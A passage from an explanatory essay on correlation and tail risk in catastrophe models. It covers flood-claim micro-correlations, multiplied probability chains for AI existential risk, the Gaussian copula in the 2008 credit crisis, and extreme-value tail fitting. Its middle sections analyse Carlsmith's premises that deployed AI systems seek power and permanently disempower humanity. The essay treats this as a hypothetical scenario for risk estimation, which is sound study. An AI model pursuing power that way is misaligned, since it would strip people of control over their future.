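| 2 | 57.4% | 19.0% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 68.7% | 99.8% |

The chance of each driver still averages 10% over all values of M. Cubing the chance at each value of M gives most of the weight to the high values, so about 96% of the probability of catastrophe comes from the roughly one run in six where M is above 1. In a real model M might stand for a regime such as an AI race, but the analyst can do the calculation without saying what it is.

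The scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the yes-or-no events they determine have a correlation of only about 0.25. An analyst who estimated 0.25 from records of events and used it as the copula's correlation would therefore understate the dependence.

### Small correlations across many exposures

Some simulations contain thousands of similar exposures, such as insured houses or firms that rely on AI systems. If the computer draws each one's loss independently, good and bad luck nearly cancel out in the average. A small correlation prevents this. For N exposures with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between every pair,

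variance of the average = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρσ².

The first term vanishes as N grows. The second approaches ρσ², and adding more exposures can't remove it.

With 1,000 exposures and a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the average is 0.021σ², compared with 0.001σ² under independence. The standard deviation is about 4.6 times as large. The 1,000 exposures provide as much diversification as 48 independent ones, and even a million would provide less than 50 independent ones.

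Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call correlations this small micro-correlations, because they lie at or below the limit of detection. An analyst would need about 10,000 observations of a pair of variables to put a correlation of 0.02 two standard errors from zero, which is far more than annual data can provide.

Kousky and Cooke found micro-correlations in US flood insurance claims by county from 1980 to 2006, adjusted for income. Between random pairs of counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and 91% of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average correlation rose to 0.23 when they compared the total claims of two groups of 100 random counties, and to 0.71 for groups of 500. When they replaced the claims with independent random numbers, grouping had practically no effect on the correlation.

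For exposures with equal variances, the correlation between two such totals is

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.04, this formula gives 0.81 for groups of 100, far above the observed 0.23. The general formula uses the average covariance and the average variance, so a few counties with very volatile claims can dominate it. Kousky and Cooke also found signs that flood claims have infinite variance, which would leave these correlations undefined. The flood data are good evidence that grouping reveals hidden dependence, but the average pairwise correlation from such data is not a reliable input to the formula. Crop insurance payments in the later work by Cooke and colleagues fit the formula better. Their average correlation was 0.13 for pairs and 0.88 for groups of 100, where the formula gives 0.94.

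Overlooking such a correlation can cause a large error. Kousky and Cooke describe an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. Expected claims are $1 million. The standard deviation is about $99,500 if the losses are independent, and $3.15 million if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. To keep its chance of insolvency below 0.5%, the insurer needs $1.26 million ($126 per policy) in the first case and $9.1 million ($911 per policy) in the second. These amounts assume that total claims follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for independent losses but may not be for correlated ones, even with 10,000 policies.

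Adding up exposures can also strengthen the dependence between extremes. Cooke and colleagues consider two groups of events that all depend on one latent variable. Each event has a 10% chance of occurring and a rank correlation of 0.5 with the latent variable. They calculate the probability that more than 70% of the events in one group occur, given that more than 70% of those in the other do. With a Gaussian copula, this probability rises from 26% for groups of 10 to 90% for groups of 100, although any two of the underlying variables have a tail dependence of zero. With the Frank copula, which links extremes more weakly, it falls from 14% to 0.1%. A model of many firms that use the same few AI systems could therefore produce almost no widespread failures or fairly frequent ones, depending on an assumption whose effect does not show up when firms are compared in pairs.

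### Chains of conditional probabilities

Many estimates of AI risk use no random draws at all. The forecaster lists the steps that lead to catastrophe, gives each a probability and multiplies. This looks like an assumption of independence, but it isn't one if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This equation holds however the steps depend on each other. At a correlation of 0.5, the three-driver example has a 10% chance of fast progress, a 32% chance of a shock given fast progress, and a 48% chance of failed safeguards given both. The product is again 1.6%. A forecaster who accounted for fast progress at both later steps, but forgot the shock when judging the safeguards, would use 32% twice and get 1.0%. Conditioning on only some of the earlier steps therefore gives too low an estimate when the steps are positively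 dependent.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known chain of this kind. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
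4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on all the previous ones. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

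The multiplication is valid, so any error must lie in the conditional probabilities or in routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. Small errors in the same direction compound. Six steps at about 61% each multiply to 5%, while six at 68% each give about 10%. Someone who adjusts each probability slightly too little for the earlier steps having happened can therefore underestimate the risk by half, even if every number looks reasonable.

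### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives Trump a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination. After Trump had passed four stages, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two by Silver's numbers, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%.

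Yudkowsky's most important objection, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably judged the later stages from his original picture of the race. He should have imagined what he would believe about Trump after watching him win the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, and so more likely to survive the next.

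A second objection is that people avoid high probabilities. The Alignment Forum's reference page *multiple stage fallacy* notes that the market price corresponded to about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market to support them, such figures might have sounded overconfident. A forecaster who won't go above 80% can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages, since ten stages multiply to 11% at 80% each, compared with 60% at 95% each.

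*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2016) advises against this style of reasoning altogether, which goes further than the objections justify. Silver's forecast is one case, so it can't show how often chains fail or whether forecasters do better without them. The equation is correct, and breaking an event into steps shows where two people disagree. Critics of Yudkowsky's position therefore propose conditioning properly and removing steps that aren't required. They also point out that a forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to an event, slightly overestimating the probability of each, and adding up the results.

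Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Carlsmith had written a shorter version, which also came to about 5%, with three premises: that such systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that the unsafe ones, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, because he might not have fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy.

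Soares also expected some catastrophes to fall outside the premises, such as someone accidentally deploying a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith suggested in reply that people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. The product of the probabilities in a chain covers only the scenarios that satisfy every premise, so it is a lower bound on the total risk.

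Neither the number of stages nor the missing routes explains most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith got about the same answer from three premises as from six, although he knew his first answer when he chose the probabilities for the second. Soares attributes the gap to disagreement about AI, such as how suddenly AI systems might gain the ability to overpower everyone else. He also told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if such systems arrived after 2070. In his view, early arrival and failed safeguards go together, so a forecaster who judged the difficulty of safety without assuming early arrival would underestimate the risk.

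### Uncertain steps drawn independently

Conditioning accounts for the dependence between events, but dependence can enter again when the forecaster is unsure of the conditional probabilities, as Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* shows. Bates asked readers of three online forums concerned with AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a chain based on Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline, and received 42 responses. To build each of 5,000 synthetic forecasts, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, regardless of whose answers it had picked for the other steps, and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humans have seen no alien civilizations.

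The median synthetic forecast put the risk close to 3%, but the arithmetic mean was 9.65% because about 5% of the forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. A low probability at one step is enough to make the product small, and a high probability at another step can't make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was a third kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. This method averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability, so very low forecasts strongly influence it. Bates compared the 1.6% with the 18.7% obtained by multiplying together the average answer for each step, and concluded that most people had overestimated the risk because they ignored uncertainty.

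The choice of average accounts for much of this result. When the computer draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. A reader asked Bates to multiply the arithmetic means of the survey answers, and the result was 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 forecasts. The 18.7% came from multiplying geometric means of odds. The simulation showed how skewed the forecasts were, but it did not lower their arithmetic mean.

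If the synthetic forecasts represent possible worlds, their arithmetic mean is the overall probability of catastrophe. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining several people's overall judgments, but that is a different task. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but considered the whole distribution more important than any average.

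Independent draws also lowered the arithmetic mean, as other readers suspected. One of them imagined an optimist who gives each of six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two forecasters' answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most draws combine low and high probabilities and hardly any have high probabilities at all six steps.

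Bates tested this by multiplying each respondent's own answers.

| How the survey answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own steps | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, although missing answers make the comparison inexact. This is the "all" effect again, now among opinions about the steps. Bates warned that the method was very sensitive to correlation, but judged that the correlations in the survey were too small to overturn the conclusion. That judgment is reasonable for the shape of the distribution, which remained skewed when Bates merged some of the steps, but not for the mean. The geometric mean was sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step.

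Keeping each respondent's answers together isn't always right either. Some people are pessimistic about every step because of a general attitude, and mixing answers across respondents would remove that bias. Others may have noticed something real that affects all the steps, such as how hard it is to control any system more capable than its makers. A modeler can't tell these two groups apart from the survey, and so should report both rows of the table and explain which one to rely on.

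### When the order of events matters

In a later essay, Bates changed the structure of the model. A chain like Carlsmith's follows a single path to catastrophe, in which every step must occur. In the new version, the outcome depends on which comes first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. The computer draws dates from the survey answers. Bates held the probabilities of the steps at their means, so only the timing varied.

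Allowing the events to arrive in any order cut the estimated risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median for alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, alignment always arrives too late, although about a fifth of the respondents expected it before a catastrophe. The size of the reduction depends on strong assumptions, including that alignment arrives in one step and removes the risk completely.

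Dependence between the dates also matters, because fast AI progress could bring both forward. Suppose that the dates of catastrophe and alignment are normally distributed around 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If they are independent, alignment comes first 41% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap between them varies less, so alignment comes first only 30% of the time. Drawing the dates independently raises the chance that the event expected later comes first, so a race model that does this will understate the risk if the dates move together.

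## Learning from the Gaussian copula in credit ratings

Before 2008, banks and credit rating agencies commonly used a Gaussian copula to estimate how often many borrowers would default at the same time. In 2007 and 2008, securities that the agencies had rated almost risk-free lost much of their value, and the losses threatened the global banking system. An AI scenario model makes the same kinds of assumptions about how often extreme outcomes occur together, so it matters which assumptions failed in the credit models.

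### Pooled loans and tranches

A bank that has made thousands of mortgages can sell them to a separate company. The company pays for them by selling securities to investors, and it passes the borrowers' repayments on to those investors. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security of this kind, backed by a pool of loans, bonds or other debts.

Most CDOs have tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The equity tranche takes losses until it is used up, then the mezzanine tranche does, and then the senior tranche. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) gives typical sizes of 5% of the pool for equity, 15% for mezzanine and 80% for senior. With these sizes, senior investors lose money only if losses exceed 20% of the pool.

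Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the arrangement with three bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The lowest of three equal tranches fails if any bond defaults, the middle one if at least two do, and the highest, or senior, tranche only if all three do. The probabilities are therefore the same as in the three-driver example, with the senior tranche's failure in place of the catastrophe. An agency that assumed independence when the correlation was 0.5 would estimate the senior tranche's chance of failure at 0.1% instead of 1.6%.

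Assuming low dependence therefore produced a large supply of apparently safe securities. Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, gave its top grade, AAA, to corporate bonds with a historical ten-year default probability of 0.19%. According to Fitch figures cited by Coval and colleagues, about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

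### Li's model

*On Default Correlation* (Li 1999) showed how to derive borrowers' joint default probabilities from their individual ones. The method models the time until each borrower defaults. The analyst first builds a curve of each borrower's probability of defaulting by any given date, usually from the extra interest that investors demand on its bonds. A copula then combines the curves into a joint distribution of default times.

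With a Gaussian copula, each run of the simulation has three steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed score for every borrower, with the chosen correlations between the scores.
2. Convert each score into a percentile.
3. Find the date at which the borrower's curve reaches that percentile. This is the simulated date of default.

Each borrower keeps its own default curve, and the correlations affect only how the default dates cluster. Li called it unrealistic to assume that defaults are independent, because they rise in recessions and fall in booms. He listed several copulas that could join the curves but used the Gaussian copula in his numerical examples. He showed that this copula was already implicit in CreditMetrics, a widely used credit model.

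In one example, a contract pays one dollar when the first of five borrowers defaults, if that happens within two years. Each borrower defaults at a rate of 10% a year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the borrowers are independent and 16 cents if they always default together. Dependence lowers the value because the contract pays if at least one borrower defaults, whereas a senior tranche fails only if many do.

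A pool of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs, and nobody could estimate a separate correlation for each. Modelers usually gave every pair the same correlation, so the model needed only one number to describe dependence, ran quickly and was easy to fit to market prices. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, all three main agencies had added the Gaussian copula to their rating tools by the end of 2004. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, add that the agencies mostly used simpler single-period models, such as CreditMetrics, and had only partly moved to Li's version by the time of the crisis.

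### The formula for a large pool

With one correlation and many similar loans, the analyst doesn't even need a simulation. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derives the distribution of losses from the shared-factor method described above, except that low scores are now the bad ones. Each borrower's score is

√ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z,

where Y is the shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and Z belongs to one borrower. A loan with default probability p defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal quantity stays below with probability p. At a given value y of the shared factor, each loan defaults with probability

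p(y) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ)].

In a very large pool, the luck of individual borrowers averages out, so the share of loans that default, L, is almost exactly p(y). A bad outcome can then come only from a bad value of Y. Finding how low Y must be for L to exceed a share x gives

P(L > x) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ].

Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default, the correlation is 0.20, and the senior tranche suffers when more than 20% of the loans default. The formula gives

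Φ[(−1.645 + 0.894 × 0.842) / 0.447] = Φ(−1.99) = 2.3%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

| Default probability of each loan | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 12% |

Along the top row, the average share of defaults stays at 5%, but the chance of losing more than a fifth of the loans rises about 200-fold. An error in the marginal distribution can change that chance almost as much. Doubling the default probability multiplies the chance of such a loss by about 170 at a correlation of 0.05 (the left-hand column) and by five at a correlation of 0.20.

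Both errors can come from data that leave out bad years. With a true default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.20, about 1% of loans default when Y is 1, and about 20% default when Y is −2. A lender with records only from good years, with Y near 1, would estimate a default probability of 1% and see few signs that defaults cluster. With that estimate, even the right correlation would give only a 0.02% chance that more than a fifth of the loans default, about a hundredth of the true figure.

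Vasicek also shows that a normal distribution is a poor fit for the losses of a pool of dependent loans. In his example, each loan has a 1% chance of default and the correlation is 0.4. To cover its losses with 99.9% probability, a lender needs enough capital for a loss 11 standard deviations above the average, which is nearly a third of the portfolio. A normal distribution would put this at 3.1 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of the portfolio. The Gaussian copula can therefore produce extreme losses for the whole pool if its inputs are right.

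### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues tested how much a rating depends on the inputs. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would recover half its value if it did. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6%, the mezzanine tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. The mezzanine tranche lost money in 2.07% of the runs, which was low enough for the lowest investment-grade rating, and the senior tranche was rated AAA.

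They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool in the same way, creating a CDO-squared, a CDO backed by tranches of other CDOs. Its mezzanine tranche also received a AAA rating, although every asset in the new pool had only just qualified as investment grade.

The next table shows what happened to each tranche's expected payoff when the bonds' default probability was 10% instead of 5%.

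| Tranche | Change in expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Junior, original pool | −55% |
| Mezzanine, original pool | −8% |
| Senior, original pool | −0.01% |
| Mezzanine, CDO-squared | −50% |

The senior tranche of the original pool kept almost all its expected payoff, but its rating fell from AAA to the A range. The top grades correspond to such small default probabilities that a tranche can become many times more likely to default while its average payoff barely changes. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared fell below the bottom of the rating scale. Even a rise in the underlying bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% took it from AAA to the BBB range, while the bonds themselves stayed within the BB range.

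A mezzanine tranche goes from no loss to total loss over a narrow range of pool losses, here 6% to 12%. A modest increase in defaults can push losses in many pools into that range at once. The simulation also understated the risk of the CDO-squared by treating defaults in different pools as independent. If all the pools were very large and depended on the same factor, that factor alone would determine whether a mezzanine tranche failed. Identical tranches would then fail together, and combining 40 of them would give no more protection than holding one.

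Coval and colleagues state the correlation as 0.20, but in the Gaussian copula model above, a ρ of 0.20 would give their mezzanine tranche about a 9% chance of loss. A ρ of about 0.04 reproduces their 2.07%. The 0.20 may be the weight on the shared factor, which has to be squared to get the correlation between two bonds, in this case 0.04. An analyst who borrows a correlation from another model needs to check which of the two it is, because confusing them can change a tail probability severalfold.

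### What happened to the ratings

The ratings did worst on CDOs backed by securities that were claims on other pools of debt, such as mortgage securities. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in this class and 14% of those it had originally rated AAA, according to a 2008 report from the Bank for International Settlements that Coval and colleagues cite. They also cite a Wall Street Journal report that rating agencies cut 27 of 30 AAA tranches underwritten by Merrill Lynch in 2007 to "junk", meaning below investment grade.

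Prices fell even further. The data company Markit compiled an index of 20 BBB-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from the first half of 2007. Coval and colleagues report that the index fell from a high of 98.35 to roughly 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008.

Downgrades and prices don't measure defaults, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Fitch's 0.19%. A downgrade is a revised opinion, and a price can fall because frightened investors have to sell. But the figures do show that the agencies were far too confident in their original ratings, since an AAA rating should rarely fall to junk within a year or two.

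The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on the safest CDO tranches, those ranking above AAA. Donnelly and Embrechts cite its main regulator as saying that defaults had cost AIG nothing on these contracts by March 2009. But the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral when the tranches lost market value or its own credit rating fell. The collateral it had posted on all its contracts of this kind rose from $2.9 billion at the end of 2007 to $32.8 billion nine months later, and AIG avoided bankruptcy only because the US government lent it money. A model that counted only defaults could have predicted the defaults on these tranches correctly without showing the danger to AIG.

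In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses in the crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, was CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets (MacKenzie 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*). *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) separately counts about $520 billion in write-downs at banks, insurers and asset managers.

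### Criticisms and early warnings

Donnelly and Embrechts's first criticism is that the Gaussian copula doesn't make defaults cluster enough in a crisis, because its tail dependence is zero. Under the large-pool formula, a Gaussian copula with a high enough correlation can still produce many defaults together. But an analyst who fits the correlation to ordinary years will have both the wrong copula and too low a correlation.

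Donnelly and Embrechts also object that the model is static. It fixes the relationship between borrowers at the start and can't represent a crisis that develops over time, with falling prices forcing sales that lower prices further. An analyst can change the correlation from one date to the next, but they say this doesn't help in extreme markets, when the model matters most.

Donnelly and Embrechts' third objection is that the model contains no economic causes. The shared factor Y has no units and no history, so a bank could not use it to work out what a 20% fall in house prices would do to a mortgage pool without first modelling how house prices affect defaults. They consider the failure to do this for the US housing market a major contributor to the crisis. They still recommend copulas for stress tests, and think many companies would have avoided the AAA tranches if they had repeated the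 pricing with other copulas.

Critics had pointed out the Gaussian copula's weakness in modelling extremes before most of these securities existed. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann described it in a 1998 report, and Embrechts mentioned it in a talk in New York in March 1999. Li told him during the coffee break that he wanted to apply copulas to credit. In October 2001, *Risk* magazine published an article on copulas and credit models by Rüdiger Frey, Alexander McNeil and a co-author. The magazine's retrospective, *Risk 25*, describes the article as a warning about the model's blind spot.

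### The 2005 correlation crisis

Market prices also gave reason to doubt the Gaussian copula in May 2005. Traders ran the model in reverse to find the correlation that would reproduce a tranche's market price. If the model were right, every tranche of the same pool would give the same correlation, because correlation is a property of the loans. But the safest tranches always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones. MacKenzie and Spears found that modelers took this as evidence of a flaw but adjusted the model to fit the prices and kept using it.

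Many hedge funds had meanwhile sold protection against losses on the equity tranche of standard CDO indices and bought protection on the mezzanine tranche. They chose the proportions so that gains and losses would offset each other if credit quality changed across companies in general. The trade earned a steady income as long as the correlation implied by prices didn't fall much.

On May 5, Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. The downgrades involved only two companies in a healthy economy, so they threatened the equity tranches, which take the first losses, but left the mezzanine tranches almost unaffected. According to people whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, one large hedge fund then closed its position. This raised the price of protection on equity tranches and lowered it on mezzanine tranches, so funds with the same trade lost money on both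 halves of it. As they closed their positions too, prices moved further. On some days, no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices.

The hedge protected the funds against changes in overall credit quality but not against changes in the dependence between borrowers. The selling also created more dependence, because funds with similar positions all reacted to the same losses. The model represented the companies in the index but not the investors using the model.

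The same failure became more frequent from 2007. Modelers had usually assumed that creditors would get back 40% of what a defaulting company owed, whatever the state of the economy. They responded to the failure by making recoveries lower when the shared factor was bad. This kept the Gaussian copula in use and corrected a real omission, since the number of defaults and the loss on each one tend to rise together.

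### The dispute over blame

Salmon (2009) made the best-known case against the copula in a magazine article, *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street*. Salmon wrote that the model had made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. The UK's financial regulator criticized a "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths" in its review of the crisis. Donnelly and Embrechts answered that the mathematics had been too simple. In a letter that the Financial Times did not publish, they compared blaming Li's formula for the crisis to blaming Einstein's E = mc² for the atomic bomb.

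MacKenzie and Spears asked why the Gaussian copula stayed in use despite its known flaws. They drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with the modelers known as "quants". Hindsight could have biased answers given after the crisis, so they gave most weight to eight interviews conducted with quants before it. Five of those quants gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, who came closest to defending it, acknowledged that it lacked fat tails.

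Quants had practical reasons to keep using the Gaussian copula. Traders at different firms could discuss a complicated deal by quoting the correlation it implied, but only if they all used similar models. Accountants and risk managers also judged trades by the market-standard model. If a trader's valuation and hedges agreed with that model, the bank could record the expected profit of a ten-year deal on the first day, which raised the trader's bonus for that year. A trader who hedged with a better model might have looked badly hedged for years. The wide use of the Gaussian copula was therefore poor evidence that its users believed it was accurate.

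The investment banks' own copula desks lost money in the crisis, but MacKenzie and Spears conclude that these losses were not large enough to bring down a bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs that the agencies had rated in two stages. One group at an agency rated the mortgage securities, and another group then used those ratings to rate the CDO built from the securities. The second group had little data on the dependence between mortgage securities and relied largely on judgment. In 2001, Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities backed by the same kind of debt, such as subprime mortgages, at 0.3, the figure it already used for two companies in the same industry.

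House prices entered the ratings at the first stage. Subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, and the default records covered years when house prices rose almost continuously. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff reportedly said that their model assumed rising prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for a long period. When prices did fall, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. Assuming that prices would rise therefore made each mortgage look too safe and hid the main reason they might all default together.

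Incentives made these errors larger. Sellers of the securities paid for the ratings, and some used software to find the highest-yielding assets that would still earn AAA. A high yield usually means that investors consider an asset risky, so this search tended to select assets whose risks the rating model missed. Agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's adjustments and found that its AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB if it had followed its model and its default standards. CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse.

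The evidence doesn't support blaming the crisis on the choice of copula alone. A different copula using default rates from a housing boom would still have given ratings that were too high, and an agency that overrode its model would have overridden a better one too. But the Gaussian copula did do harm, because it let agencies and investors summarize a poorly understood dependence in one number, and the AAA ratings depended heavily on that number.

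### What carries over to AI simulations

Credit modelers had far more data than anyone who models AI catastrophes. Li could use current bond prices for each borrower and Moody's records of corporate defaults from 1920 to 1996, in which 7.3% of B-rated companies defaulted within one year and 29.5% within five. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2006) tested a standard assumption about why companies default together on US corporate data from 1979 to 2004. There is no record of AI catastrophes, and no market price from which to estimate how likely safeguards are to fail when AI progress is fast. An analyst therefore can't fit a Gaussian copula to AI catastrophes the way traders fitted it to tranches.

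But the ratings failed most severely where credit data were scarce. Subprime mortgage securities had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices, so the agencies combined a short, favorable record with a judgment about correlation. An AI simulation has to rely on similar inputs. Several years in which safeguards worked may show only how well they work when there is no race between developers or economic crisis. An analyst who uses those years to set the 10% chance of failed safeguards in the three-driver example may underestimate both the chance of failure and how strongly it depends on the other drivers.

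Joining existing models of AI scenarios can repeat the error of the two-stage ratings, even if each model is reasonable by itself. If the first model averages over a common cause, the second can't recover it. To keep the common cause, the analyst has to run both models under the same conditions, for example with and without an AI race, before combining the results.

Analysts can check for a mismatch like the one between tranches by using expert estimates instead of market prices. In the three-driver example, a correlation of 0.5 gives each pair of drivers a 3.2% chance of occurring together and all three a 1.6% chance. Suppose an expert agrees with 3.2% for each pair but puts the chance of all three at 2.5%. No Gaussian copula with a single correlation can match both answers. The analyst should then ask what the expert thinks links all three drivers, instead of choosing a correlation that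 fits only one answer.

The large-pool formula applies only when there are many similar exposures and none dominates the total. Thousands of firms that rely on the same AI systems might qualify, but AI progress, a market crash and failed safeguards are three different things, and their individual variation does not average out. The change in recovery rates applies more widely. If a race makes catastrophe more likely and leaves governments less able to respond, the simulation should draw the damage from a worse distribution in runs with a race.

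If a regulator allowed a company to release an AI system whenever the simulated risk was below some limit, the company would have a reason to look for designs and assumptions that lower the estimate, as sellers of CDOs did. Agreement among forecasters who use the same model would be weak evidence that they are right, especially if they adjust their inputs to keep their forecasts close together.

Credit modelers got a warning in 2005, when prices moved in ways their model could not reproduce. Forecasts of AI progress get similar tests, and the AI Futures Model failed one in November 2026. But before a catastrophe happens, there is no such test of the probability that fast progress, an economic shock and failed safeguards would lead to one.

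## Choosing how fat each driver's tail should be

The rating agencies took their default rates from years of rising house prices, so the marginal distributions they fed into the copula were already wrong. Modelers of AI scenarios can make the same mistake with any driver that varies in size, such as a market fall, a death toll or the cost of a cyberattack. Most records of such events contain many moderate cases and few extreme ones, so the modeler has to extend the distribution beyond the data.

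### Two tails that agree at the 90th percentile

Suppose the economic shock in the three-driver example counts as severe when it costs more than $1 trillion, its 90th percentile. The table compares two marginal distributions that share this 90th percentile. One has an exponential tail and the other a fat tail with a tail index α of 1.5.

| Cost of the shock exceeds | Exponential tail | Fat tail, α = 1.5 |
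|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| $2 trillion | 1% | 3.5% |
| $5 trillion | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| $10 trillion | 0.00000001% | 0.3% |

The shock that occurs once in 10,000 runs costs $4 trillion under the exponential tail and $100 trillion, about a year of world output, under the fat tail. Data on fifty past shocks would hardly help the modeler choose between the two. On average, 0.5 of the fifty would cost more than $2 trillion under the exponential tail and 1.8 under the fat tail, so a record with one such shock is consistent with both.

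Switching from the exponential tail to the fat one leaves the probability of catastrophe in the three-driver example unchanged but makes the catastrophes worse. If the drivers are independent, the average shock in the catastrophic runs costs $3 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion.

### Fitting a tail to the events above a threshold

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. Its main tool for this task ignores ordinary events and describes only the excesses, the amounts by which large events pass a high threshold u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, for a large class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

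P(X − u ≤ w, given that X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here w is the size of the excess, σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat and its tail index α is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − e^(−w/σ). If ξ is negative, the quantity has an upper limit at u − σ/ξ.

The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. Applying it to data also requires that the events are roughly independent and come from one distribution that doesn't change. The method then has four steps:

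1. Choose a threshold. A low one leaves more events to work with, but the generalized Pareto formula may not yet describe the tail accurately, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. A plot of the average excess against the threshold helps. It rises in a straight line for a fat tail and stays flat for an exponential one.
2. Find the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it works well if ξ is above −1/2.
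3. Move the threshold and fit again. If the formula holds, ξ stays the same and only σ changes.
4. Extrapolate. If n_u of n events exceed the threshold, the probability of exceeding a larger value x is

P(X > x) = (n_u/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose 20 out of 200 past shocks cost more than $1 trillion, and the fit gives ξ = 0.67 and σ = $0.67 trillion. The chance that a shock costs more than $10 trillion is then 0.1 × (1 + 9)^(−1.5), or 0.3%, as in the table.

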